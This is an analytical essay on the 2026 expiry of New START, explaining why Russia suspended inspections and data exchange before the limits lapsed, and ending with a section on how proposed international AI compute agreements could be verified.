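Putin announced his offer at a meeting of Russia's Security Council on 22 September, as Liang (2025) reported in *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension*. The offer covered only the treaty's "central quantitative restrictions" and did not include inspections, data exchange or notifications. Putin said the offer would work only if the United States took no steps to "undermine or disrupt the existing balance of deterrence potentials", according to RFE/RL.

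The offer also left out the treaty's definitions, as the analysts Jeffrey Lewis and Aaron Stein (2026) pointed out in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over*. Lewis argued that Russia was already breaking New START by basing the Oreshnik in Belarus. New START covered land-based ballistic missiles with ranges above 5,500 kilometres and banned both sides from basing them abroad. Russia calls the Oreshnik an intermediate-range missile, which would put it outside the treaty. Without agreed definitions or a commission to settle such questions, each government could decide for itself what counted towards the limits of 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers.

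*Beware Russia Bearing Arms Control Gifts*, from the British defence institute RUSI, urged American officials to ask why Putin was making the offer then. One plausible answer is that a freeze would have constrained the United States more than Russia, because Washington was planning for China's growing arsenal as well as Russia's. The condition about the balance of deterrence also made it easy for Moscow to withdraw. Some Russian officials had suggested that new American missile defences might affect Russia's willingness to keep the limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026).

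The offer still had some value. Without inspections, American intelligence could probably have detected a large Russian build-up, but not a small excess over the warhead limit. In return for a year's restraint, Washington would have had a public Russian promise to check against satellite evidence.

Donald Trump seemed receptive at first. When a reporter asked him about the proposal on 5 October, he said, "Sounds like a good idea to me," according to the Arms Control Association's *100 Days to Expiration of Last U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Limitation Treaty*. But in January 2026 he told The New York Times that China should be part of any extension.

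### Why the treaty could not be extended again

New START allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. *End of New START*, by the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, says that keeping the treaty itself in force would probably have required both countries to ratify it again. The center thought the US Senate was unlikely to provide the necessary two-thirds vote, but expected less difficulty in the Russian parliament.

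The governments could have kept the limits without the treaty. The centre gives the example of SALT II, a 1979 agreement on long-range weapons that the United States never ratified. In 1981 Washington and Moscow agreed to abide by it anyway, and did so until the United States abandoned its limits in 1986. The Congressional Research Service notes that a political commitment of this kind may not need a Senate vote.

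SALT I's cap on missile launchers expired in 1977, and no treaty in force limited long-range missiles again until START took effect in 1994. The common claim that February 2026 was the first time in half a century without binding limits on the two arsenals therefore depends, as Lewis and Stein discussed, on whether one counts the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, which remained in force throughout those years. By 2026 the two countries had no such treaty left.

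### Washington's reasons

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, said that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. Fox News reported that he called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate in 2026". American officials cited China's build-up, Russia's shorter-range weapons and its violations of the treaty as their reasons.

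China was the main reason. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wrote that China's nuclear stockpile had grown from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and would pass 1,000 by 2030. DiNanno's colleague Christopher Yeaw divided the problem into six blocks, the long-range and shorter-range nuclear forces of the United States, Russia and China. He said in RFE/RL's *New START: No 'Gentleman's Agreement' Between US, Russia* that the treaty covered two of them.

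This is a serious argument against another long treaty with Russia alone, since the United States would be accepting limits designed for one rival while facing two. It is less convincing against a one-year freeze, because the numerical limits restricted deployed weapons, not planning or preparation, and Washington could have kept pressing China to join talks in the meantime. China urged the United States to accept the Russian offer but refused to negotiate over its own weapons, because it has far fewer than the United States and Russia, which hold more than 5,000 warheads each.

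Russia's shorter-range weapons, which probably number in the thousands, had never been under a treaty limit either. But the United States knew that when it signed New START in 2010 and extended it in 2021. Lynn Rusten, a former senior American arms control official, agreed that the weapons were a long-standing concern but told Fox News that New START would have been a good foundation for negotiating something better. Letting the treaty lapse gave Washington more freedom to build up its arsenal, which might persuade Russia to negotiate, but it also removed the limits on the weapons the treaty did cover.

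Trump said that Russia had "grossly violated" the treaty. This fairly describes the refused inspections and missing data, but the State Department had reported only a possible small excess over the warhead limit. If Washington had accepted Putin's offer, it would have kept limiting its own forces without regaining inspections or data. The public record shows no US counter-offer to keep the limits if Russia resumed sending notifications.

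### The days around 5 February 2026

American, Russian and Ukrainian delegations were meeting in Abu Dhabi that week to discuss a settlement of the war. On 5 February the news website Axios reported that the American and Russian negotiators had also discussed New START. In later accounts of the Axios story, Kommersant wrote that the two sides had agreed to observe the treaty's terms for at least six months, while RFE/RL wrote that they were moving closer to a deal.

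The same day, Trump posted that he preferred negotiating a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" to prolonging the old one, according to the Congressional Research Service. His spokeswoman, Karoline Leavitt, said she knew of no interim agreement.

Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, said on 6 February that both sides in Abu Dhabi had recognised the need to start arms control talks as soon as possible. But he found it "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to an Associated Press report, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, in the Los Angeles Times. Russia may have wanted a written commitment that Washington could not simply deny. Yet five days later, Russian officials said Russia would stay within the central limits as long as the United States did, which was itself an informal promise.

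On 17 February Yeaw said that he knew of no "gentleman's agreement", that the United States was no longer bound by the limits, and that any decision about its forces rested with the president and the Pentagon. His statement makes a firm six-month deal unlikely, but the negotiators in Abu Dhabi may still have reached an understanding that Yeaw did not know about and Trump did not endorse.

On 5 February the US military command in Europe announced that the United States and Russia would restore high-level military dialogue, which had stopped in 2021, before the invasion (*A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends*, Los Angeles Times). Such contacts can help prevent an accident from escalating, but they do not replace the data that New START provided.

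The expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or hiding weapons from them. The Congressional Research Service reports that some experts suggest a political promise not to interfere, among other measures, in the absence of a treaty. The separate agreements on notice of missile launches and major exercises did not expire with New START.

### Changes in the forces

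By July 2026 the United States had not officially announced an increase in its nuclear warheads. The Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta (2026) reported that Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, acknowledged this but claimed the United States had confirmed it was ready to load reserve warheads quickly and refit some aircraft to carry nuclear weapons.

Rusten estimated that each country could add several hundred warheads to its existing missiles and bombers, though it would take time. Submarines are an obvious place to add them. The United States had reduced the usable missile tubes on each of its 14 submarines from 24 to 20 to meet New START's limits, and Lewis believes the navy could reverse the change fairly easily. Reopening all 56 tubes and filling them with missiles carrying four warheads each would add 224 warheads. It would also support Russia's long-standing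 complaint that the conversions were reversible.

The Pentagon's nuclear strategy review may reduce the pressure for such an increase. In August 2026 the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* described plans to put more emphasis on shorter-range weapons and less on "damage limitation", the ability to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces before they can be used. Damage limitation requires more American warheads as enemy arsenals grow, so dropping it would weaken the case for a larger long-range force. Congressional supporters of a bigger arsenal were alarmed. The plans could also increase the number of shorter-range weapons, which Washington had criticised New START for leaving out.

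Russia has continued replacing its older missiles. In November 2026 its Defence Ministry released a video of crews lowering a Yars ICBM into a silo as part of that year's planned rearmament, according to the Romanian newspaper Cotidianul. New START had allowed modernisation, so the video is not evidence of a build-up. The treaty's notifications and data would have helped the United States work out how the new missile changed Russia's warhead total.

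### Proposals for talks

The arms control talks that Peskov had called urgent did not take place. In June Ryabkov said that Moscow had noticed American signals about discussing strategic stability, possibly bilaterally, but that there was no dialogue. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that any full dialogue would require, among other things, a change in American policy towards Russia. In August, six months after the treaty expired, a source told Kommersant that Russia saw no point in making new proposals.

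Washington and Moscow also disagreed about who should take part. The United States wanted China included, while Russia said a wider treaty would have to cover Britain and France. Dmitry Medvedev, who had signed New START as Russia's president, said the American terms meant there would never be a treaty.

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen for the first three-way summit between the United States, Russia and China. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) sets no arms limits and no date for talks. The three countries, along with Britain and France, had endorsed the same sentence about nuclear war in January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

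According to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*, Xi proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three powers to communicate in a crisis. China still wanted the United States and Russia to make deep cuts before it accepted limits of its own. The day after the summit, Ryabkov told Interfax that there were no grounds to expect formal two-way or three-way arms control talks soon. He said the declaration might become a starting point, but that nuclear risks could not be separated from everything else that affects strategic stability. Russia has long used that argument to bring missile defence and other non-nuclear weapons into the discussion.

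### What Congress lost

When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it required the government to report regularly on the treaty. NTI's *New START Has Expired. Congress's Oversight Tools Shouldn't* lists the duties that ended with it:

- to tell the Senate of any sign that Russia planned to break out of the limits
- to certify each year that American satellites and other sensors were good enough to monitor Russian compliance
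- to brief senators before and after each meeting of the treaty's commission
- to report each year on how the treaty was working
- to report each year on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons

The public also loses the unclassified version of the yearly treaty report, which the State Department used to publish. The public learned from those reports about the doubts over Russia's warhead count in 2024. Congress can still ask for classified briefings, but the government no longer has to produce these assessments on a fixed schedule.

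NTI proposed that Congress use the annual defence bill to require an assessment before the United States exceeds the old New START limits. The assessment would cover the cost, the likely Russian and Chinese responses, the views of allies and the government's plans for arms control.

### How much of this the war caused

New START would have expired on 5 February 2026 even without the war, and replacing it would still have been difficult. Before the invasion, the United States wanted a successor to cover all Russian nuclear warheads, while Russia wanted to include missile defence and weapons in space. Any new treaty would also have needed 67 votes in the Senate.

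The war made a successor to New START much less likely. It ended the talks that had begun in 2021, and Russia later refused to resume them because of American support for Ukraine. It also led to the suspension, which gave American opponents of the treaty a strong argument about Russian violations.

Washington declined Russia's offer to keep the limits for another year mainly because of China, not the war in Ukraine. Russia made the offer while it was still fighting there, and Trump's first administration had demanded Chinese participation in 2020, two years before the invasion. Russian violations made the offer easier to refuse, since accepting it would not have brought back inspections. But DiNanno also objected to a treaty with only one other nuclear power, and that objection would have applied even if Russia had allowed every inspection.

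## Why verification lapsed before the limits

New START's limits lasted almost three years longer than its data exchange. The table lists the measures in the order they stopped and shows whether each required Russians and Westerners to meet in person.

| Measure | When it stopped | Who stopped it | Did the two sides have to meet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic stability dialogue | February 2022 | United States | Yes, but a third country would do |
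| New START inspections | March 2020 (pause); August 2022 (refusal) | Both governments; then Russia | Yes, on the host's own bases |
| New START commission | Last met in October 2021; session cancelled in November 2022 | Russia | Yes, but a third country would do |
| New START notifications | 28 February 2023; 1 June 2023 | Russia; then the United States | No |
| New START data exchange | March 2023 | Russia; then the United States | No |
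| Russia's ratification of the test ban | 3 November 2023 | Russia | No |
| Russia's membership of the CFE Treaty | 7 November 2023, after a suspension in 2007 | Russia | Yes, for inspections |
| New START's central limits | 5 February 2026 | Neither: the treaty expired | No |
| Launch notices under the 1988 agreement | Still in force after New START expired | Nobody | No |
| Test-ban monitoring stations in Russia | Still sending data in autumn 2026 | Nobody | No, Russian specialists run them |

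### Talks stopped before inspections

Verification lapsed before the limits did, but talks had already stopped. The United States broke off the strategic stability dialogue six months before Russia closed its bases to inspectors.

Inspections had also been suspended since March 2020 because of COVID-19. Kacprzyk (2023), in *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, a bulletin of the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), pointed out that suspending them in 2023 only confirmed the existing situation. The war kept inspections from restarting, and preventing a restart is easier than ending a programme that is already running. Because the pandemic had already stopped the visits, it is impossible to know whether Russia would have turned American teams away the week it invaded in February 2022 or let them keep visiting its bases for months.

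Verification does not always lapse before limits. When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, it gave up both within a few months of each other.

The last column of the table partly explains the order in which the measures stopped. By the end of November 2022, Russia and the United States had stopped every bilateral measure in the table that required them to meet. The measures that needed only messages lasted longer. Russia stopped sending New START data and notifications in early 2023 but kept sending launch notices to Washington and seismic recordings to Vienna. Any explanation of the sequence also has to cover why Russia stopped some of these messages and not others, and why it decided to keep the limits.

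### Leverage over aid to Ukraine

On the day Putin announced the suspension, Heather Williams of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that the fate of New START was "really about Ukraine". She thought Russia had probably tried and failed to use the treaty to make the United States stop supporting Kyiv, as Bugos reported.

If Russia had simply wanted to be rid of New START, it could have withdrawn. By suspending the treaty instead, it kept something it could offer to restore. The Russian Foreign Ministry came close to saying this in its statement of 21 February 2023. It said Russia could reverse the suspension if Washington made honest efforts towards "general de-escalation", and that until then any steps to accommodate Washington on the treaty were "absolutely out of the question".

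Leverage is a good explanation for Russia's actions in February 2023 but a poor one for August 2022, when it first closed its bases to inspectors. At that time, Russia complained about flights and visas and did not ask the United States to stop arming Ukraine.

Russia's choice of threat was also oddly mild, since exceeding the limits would have alarmed Washington far more than withholding data. The PISM bulletin suggests that Russia held back because it could not gain a meaningful advantage in an arms race and the costs would fall more heavily on its weaker economy.

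The pressure did not work. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep part of the treaty, its limits, for another year without demanding a change in American policy on Ukraine. Knox calls this a serious departure from Putin's earlier position. Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said no negotiations were necessary and Washington only had to state that it would not exceed the limits. Knox thinks the United States had called Putin's bluff.

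### The end of insulation

Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control researcher, gave a simpler explanation in February 2023. He said Russia had made a political decision to suspend New START because its relations with the United States were bad. "Whatever insulation there was between arms control and U.S.-Russian relations is gone," he wrote, in a post that Bugos quotes. By insulation he meant the two governments' habit of keeping arms control going while they quarrelled about other things.

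On this account, cooperating with an enemy had become unacceptable in itself, so Russia need not have wanted anything in return. There is good evidence for this. The Foreign Ministry called arms control "inseparable from the geopolitical, military and strategic reality". The cancelled commission meeting in Cairo also fits, because according to Pavel Podvig, officials had agreed to meet and Russia's political leaders then overruled them.

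Washington had also linked arms control to the war. It broke off the dialogue over the invasion, but a year later Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States would discuss strategic arms limits with Russia "irrespective of anything else going on in the world" (quoted in *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty*).

Baklitskiy's explanation doesn't account for which measures Russia dropped. Bad relations may have been necessary for the suspension, but if hostility had been enough to end arms control, Russia would have had no reason to keep warning the United States about missile launches or to promise to observe the limits. A historical comparison in War on the Rocks also concludes that arms control is possible in tense periods as well as better ones.

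### The strikes on Engels

Putin gave a more specific reason for refusing inspectors, which was that Ukraine was attacking the bases they wanted to visit.

Engels-2, an air base near the Russian city of Saratov, houses Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers and lies about 600 kilometres east of the territory Ukraine then controlled, according to Jennings (2022), writing for the defence publisher Janes. On 5 December 2022, attacks hit Engels-2 and a second air base, Dyagilevo, near Ryazan. Russia's Defence Ministry said Ukraine had carried out the attacks with Soviet-made jet drones. Three Russian servicemen died, and Ukraine did not directly claim responsibility, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Moscow Says 3 Killed in Ukrainian Drone Attacks on Air Bases*. Jennings wrote that two Tu-95s were reported damaged.

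A second strike hit Engels on 26 December. British military intelligence judged it highly likely that Russia had responded by dispersing its bombers, especially to airfields farther from Ukraine, according to Espreso's *Russia redeploys aircraft to airfields remote from Ukraine*.

The first strike caused shock in Moscow, where many commentators stressed that it was the first direct hit on any part of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, according to the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). PRIO also noted that the bombers at Engels were constantly launching cruise missiles at Ukraine. Ukraine therefore had an ordinary military reason to attack the base.

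Eleven weeks after the first strike, Putin used it to justify the suspension. He said that NATO specialists had helped equip and update the drones, and that for their countries to ask to inspect Russian bases "simply sounds insane", according to the Kremlin's transcript (2023). He also objected to inspectors looking at new land-based weapons that he had put on combat duty a week earlier.

Some of this fear was reasonable. An inspector on an air base might notice how the guards work, where crews store fuel, or how much damage the last attack did, and the United States was sharing intelligence with Ukraine. But Russia had closed all its bases to inspectors four months before the strike on Engels, and its statement at the time did not mention attacks on bases.

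Ukraine did not need inspectors to find the bombers, either. The Moscow Times reported that a week before the first strike, the press published satellite images of about two dozen parked at Engels.

Russia's conduct after the strikes is also hard to reconcile with the argument. It kept sending New START notifications, which reported changes in the location of weapons, for another twelve weeks, including the period when it was apparently moving its bombers. If Russia had regarded the treaty mainly as a source of targets for Ukraine, it should have stopped sending them in December. It may have thought Washington learned little from them that it couldn't learn from satellites, but then the danger of exposure cannot explain why Russia stopped in February.

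The strikes made readmitting inspectors much harder for any Russian leader to defend. They came too late to explain the original refusal.

### Unequal access

The wartime travel restrictions are a more plausible explanation for Russia's refusal in August 2022 than the strikes are, because the restrictions affected only inspections, the one part of New START that Russia stopped that summer.

But the two sides sent each other data electronically, so Russia needed a reason other than flights and visas to stop sending it in 2023.

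In his February speech, Putin went further than the Foreign Ministry had in August. He claimed that Washington had either ignored Russia's "repeated applications" to inspect American sites or rejected them on formal pretexts. He gave no dates and named no sites. The State Department says Russia had not announced an inspection in the United States since February 2020. Putin may have meant Russian attempts to arrange travel, which is different from announcing an inspection under the treaty.

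### Cheap checks and useful limits

Another explanation is that verification was worth less to Russia in 2023 than the limits were. Russia had already gone three years without inspecting American bases, so it gave up little by refusing inspections. Losing American data was a bigger sacrifice, but the United States publishes a great deal about its nuclear forces in budgets and congressional testimony, while Russia publishes much less.

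The limits were worth more to Russia than verification because they also restrained the United States. Knox uses estimates from the Federation of American Scientists to show how many reserve warheads each country could add to its existing missiles.

| Where the warheads would go | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine missiles | 950 | 352 |
| Land-based missiles | 400 | 376 |
| Total | 1,350 | 728 |

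The table leaves out bombers because either side could already move more bombs to its bomber bases without breaking the limit. On these figures, ending the warhead limit would have let the United States add almost twice as many warheads to its missiles as Russia could. The gap is widest for submarines. Both countries had also planned their new weapons around New START's limits, so keeping to them required no major change.

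The estimates of Russia's reserves might be too low, and Russia may be able to build new warheads faster than the United States can. The American advantage could therefore disappear in a long arms race. But Russia was fighting an expensive war and had good reason not to start an arms race while it was behind.

This explanation also covers the CFE Treaty. By Russia's account, the treaty's ceilings were no longer restraining NATO properly when Russia abandoned them in 2007. Russia also had less reason to value the checks. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, it considered CFE inspections too intrusive and tried to foil Western ones when it could.

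Verification was easy to drop, which explains why Russia chose to drop it rather than the limits. It doesn't explain why Russia dropped anything, because sending a data file twice a year is also easy.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states accept inspections only when these reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that they endanger it. An inspector who confirms that a base holds no forbidden weapons, for example, also learns things that would help an enemy attack it.

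They set this out in a mathematical model with two states. One state could secretly build weapons. The other watches it, and can respond by attacking or by building weapons of its own. The probability that the watching state catches a violation in any given period is written τ (tau), and it rises as the first state opens itself to more monitoring. An agreement that relies on inspections is possible only if

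τ_min ≤ τ_max

Here τ_min is the lowest level of monitoring that would deter cheating. It is higher when a state could build the forbidden weapons quickly, or when those weapons would make a big difference in a war. τ_max is the highest level of monitoring that is safe for the inspected state. Above it, the other side would gain more from exploiting what it had learned than from keeping the agreement.

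If τ_min is below τ_max, the two states can settle on any level in between. If τ_min is above τ_max, no inspection system will satisfy both states, even if both want to avoid an arms race.

War lowers τ_max because the same information becomes more useful to an enemy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deterring cheating takes a 50 percent chance of detection, and that in peacetime a state can safely allow inspections that give a 70 percent chance. An agreement is then possible. If the state goes to war, what inspectors see could guide a drone strike days later, so the safe level might fall to 40 percent. That is too low to deter cheating, so an agreement is no longer possible, even though the inspectors follow the same rules as before and the state may not be hiding any forbidden weapons.

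A state can use its own satellites without asking the other side for access. If satellites alone give a 50 percent chance of detection, the two states don't need inspectors, and the agreement can survive the drop in τ_max. Coe and Vaynman call this a closed deal.

They apply the theory to Iraq before the American invasion of 2003, when Iraq's situation resembled the one Putin complained of. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that protected him. The United States was trying to help his domestic opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials mostly took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The case is a reason not to treat Russia's refusal of inspectors as proof that it was cheating on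 New START.

Negotiators can sometimes ease the problem by designing checks that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one missile plant, a sensor could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In 1988 George Shultz, the US secretary of state, told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of inspections against their effect on American security, according to meeting minutes quoted in Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement*.

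The theory explains several rows of the first table. Inspections exposed the most and were the first of New START's own checks to stop. Launch notices and seismic recordings expose very little about a country's forces, and Russia kept sending both. The theory is less good at explaining what happened to the commission, because a meeting in Egypt would have revealed nothing about a Russian air base.

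The survival of the limits is harder to explain. If war had made adequate checks unsafe, the warhead limit should have collapsed along with the checks, yet Russia apparently stayed at or near it for at least two years. The limit probably survived because American satellites could still detect any violation large enough to matter. Coe and Vaynman point out that a cap of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few extra weapons would change less. They would change even less under a cap of 1,550. In 2023 New START in effect became a closed deal, which worked well for launchers but only roughly for warheads.

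The model also includes only two countries, and it explains why they make agreements rather than why they abandon them. In Russia's case, a third country, Ukraine, was carrying out the strikes. This does not weaken the argument much, because the United States could pass information to Ukraine, but it means Russia had to worry about a leak as well as an American attack.

In her book, Vaynman also finds that hostile states are most willing to risk an agreement with intrusive inspections when they have become unsure whether the other side would cheat. A state that is 90 percent sure of the answer has little reason to accept inspections to find out. By 2023 Russia's leaders were saying publicly that the United States wanted to inflict a "strategic defeat" on them, which suggests they had little doubt about American intentions.

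### SALT, Kosovo and Crimea

Earlier crises help separate these explanations. The first American-Soviet agreements on long-range weapons, the SALT agreements of the 1970s, relied on satellites for verification. Coe and Vaynman argue that talks on freezing the two arsenals failed in 1964 because satellites could not yet check the result well enough, and that the similar SALT I talks later succeeded because they could.

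Soviet troops were fighting US-armed guerrillas in Afghanistan throughout the years when the two governments informally kept to SALT II. This is the closest precedent for what happened to New START's limits after 2023. Under SALT II, each side monitored the other by satellite, without on-site inspections, so neither could retaliate by barring inspectors.

During the Kosovo war of 1999, NATO was in something like Russia's later position. It began bombing Yugoslavia on 24 March, over strong Russian objections. Talks suffered first, as they did in 2022. Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Yevgeny Primakov postponed a meeting due that month, according to the Arms Control Association, and START II, which was awaiting a vote in the Russian parliament, lost momentum. But six days into the bombing, Russia signed a preliminary agreement to adapt the CFE Treaty, according to the Association's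 *CFE Parties Outline Adapted Treaty; Limits to Allow NATO Growth*. On the same day, President Boris Yeltsin repeated his support for the START process.

In May, Russian inspectors visited NATO forces in Macedonia and Albania under the CFE Treaty while the bombing continued. Russia later complained that NATO and the two host countries had obstructed them, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Russia Complains of CFE Violation by NATO* (1999). Still, an alliance at war let in inspectors from a country that sympathised with its enemy. NATO risked less than Russia would have by admitting inspectors in 2022, because Yugoslavia had little ability to strike the inspected forces.

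Evidence about nuclear inspections during the Kosovo war is thinner. The commission for the 1991 START treaty closed its twentieth session on 28 July 1999, some weeks after the bombing ended. At that session the United States promised to speed up its inspections of bombers that Ukraine was destroying (U.S. Department of Defense, *U.S. Unilateral Statement On Reducing the Timeframe for Heavy Bomber Elimination Inspections*, 1999). The treaty's institutions clearly survived the crisis, but this does not prove that American teams inspected Russian missile bases during the bombing.

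In March 2014, after Russian forces moved into Crimea, the Pentagon halted military cooperation with Russia. Russia threatened to bar New START inspectors in retaliation, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Unnamed Defence Ministry officials told Russian media that threats from the United States and NATO were an "unfriendly gesture" that allowed Moscow to declare force majeure, an event beyond its control. The Arms Control Association noted that the treaty's protocol allowed a host to cancel an inspection only for this reason.

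In 2014, eight years before it closed its bases to inspectors, Russia considered using inspections as leverage and threatened to halt them, but they continued in full. Halting them then would have meant giving up its own visits to American bases, which the pandemic had already stopped by 2022. American aid to Ukraine was also far smaller in 2014, so the comparison cannot isolate one cause.

### The explanation that fits best

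The best explanation is that Russia wanted to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine, and chose measures it could withhold from Washington alone without losing much itself. By early 2023, inspections, commission meetings, notifications and data all fit that description. The monitoring stations did not, because their recordings also went to more than 180 other countries. Launch notices were bilateral, but they protected Russia too, as did the limits, which kept the United States from deploying its larger reserve of warheads.

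The other explanations still help explain why Russia refused inspections. Russia cited the travel restrictions when it refused them in August 2022, and the strikes on Engels then made it much less likely to allow them. Even if it had not wanted leverage, Russia might well have kept Americans away from its bomber bases for the rest of the war.

This conclusion rests largely on the Russian government's public statements, and the government had reasons to present its motives selectively. Records of the decision to cancel the Cairo meeting would be the most useful evidence. They would support the leverage explanation if they showed Russia's leaders discussing American weapons deliveries, and would give more weight to the fear of exposure if they showed them discussing the safety of their bases.

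The United States could also have tested Russia's motives by offering to inspect only submarine bases and missile silos far from the war. Acceptance would have made Russia's fear for its bomber bases look sincere, while a refusal would have suggested that the fear was mostly an excuse. Neither government has disclosed such an offer.

Russia's behaviour after the war may show more clearly why it stopped verification. If it offers to restore data and notifications once American aid to Ukraine ends, it was probably withholding them as leverage. Putin's proposal of September 2025 suggests otherwise. He no longer demanded a change in American policy on Ukraine as a condition for keeping the limits, but he still did not offer to send any notifications. By then Russia may have decided that it did not need verification at all.

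## The checks that AI agreements would rely on

By December 2026 no treaty allowed rival governments to inspect each other's AI data centres. The United States and China had only announced, in late September, a dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China called it an AI dialogue, but the two governments' texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) otherwise match closely. Their passages on AI contain no limits and no way to verify compliance.

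In November Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the United States and China were still setting up the incident channel, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report. They also planned to share good practice in testing advanced models (EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026)). Later that month Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI, but no written statement from their meeting included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Public reports do not make clear whether the dialogue itself met.

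The incident channel would work somewhat like the missile launch notices that continued during the war in Ukraine, in that each government would report on its own systems. The understanding on military decisions would be much harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as barely verifiable today and only partly verifiable after five years of serious effort. They are more hopeful about data centres, which are the subject of most of the detailed proposals.

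### What an agreement would count

Most of these proposals would limit or monitor compute, the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Data and algorithms matter too, but they are easy to copy and hide. Advanced AI chips are physical objects, and only a handful of companies can make them or their main components.

The strictest detailed draft agreement comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI much smarter than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10²². Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 used about four times the 10²⁴ limit. No one could keep more computing power than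 that of 16 H100s outside a monitored site. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Two of the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) set the ban a thousand times higher, at 10²⁷ operations. The threshold determines how small a hidden data centre the checks have to find. The table assumes that each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a realistic rate for an H100 in a large training run.

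| H100s or equivalent at one site | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations | Time to reach 10²⁷ operations | Would satellites find the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 years | 4,000 years | No |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 63 years | Probably not |
| 10,000 | 2 days | 6 years | Usually, unless the owner hides it |
| 100,000 | 6 hours | 8 months | Probably, even if the owner tries to hide it |

Breaking the looser limit would require a site so large that satellites would probably find it. A violator could break MIRI's limit in about three weeks with 1,000 chips, at a site that would not look unusual from above.

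The limit would also have to keep falling, whereas New START's three ceilings stayed the same throughout. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ would have to drop to about 4 × 10²² to keep the same capabilities out of reach. The MIRI draft would therefore also restrict research into better algorithms, and no one can verify compliance with that restriction by counting chips.

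### The proposed checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, gives an inspector of AI two separate tasks. The first is to check that the owner has accurately declared how it uses its chips and that those uses are allowed. The second is to make sure that the owner has no undeclared uses or hidden chips. The table lists the main tools proposed for these tasks and how far each depends on the host, the state whose data centres are being inspected.

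| Check | What it measures | Who must be present | Can the host stop it? | Maturity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Buildings, cooling equipment, heat | Nobody | No, but it can hide or disguise a site | Ready for large sites |
| Electricity records | Heavy, constant power use | Nobody, but utilities must share data | Yes, by withholding the records | Useful for large sites |
| Declarations and chip inventories | Who owns which chips, and where | Inspectors, to check samples | Yes, by no longer reporting | Technically simple, but older chips are hard to trace |
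| Data-centre inspections | Which chips are there, signs of tampering | Foreign inspectors | Yes, by refusing entry | Ready |
| Reruns of training records | Whether declared work produced the declared model | Both sides, at a shared computing site | Yes, by withholding the records | Unsolved research problems |
| Devices beside chips | Data traffic or power use | Installers, then occasional inspectors | Yes, but the other side would notice | Needs development and testing |
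| Features inside chips | What code and data a chip used | Occasional inspectors | Yes, by tampering or replacing chips | Early versions exist, probably insecure |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | What employees know | Interviewers with regular access to staff | Yes, by blocking access or intimidating staff | Ready, but of uncertain reliability |

States could also use their own spies and intercepted communications, as they already do, without asking the host for anything.

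### Finding the chips

A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts of electricity and gives off the same amount of heat. Removing that heat takes large cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. They caution that the 10-megawatt detection threshold rests on this one public analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

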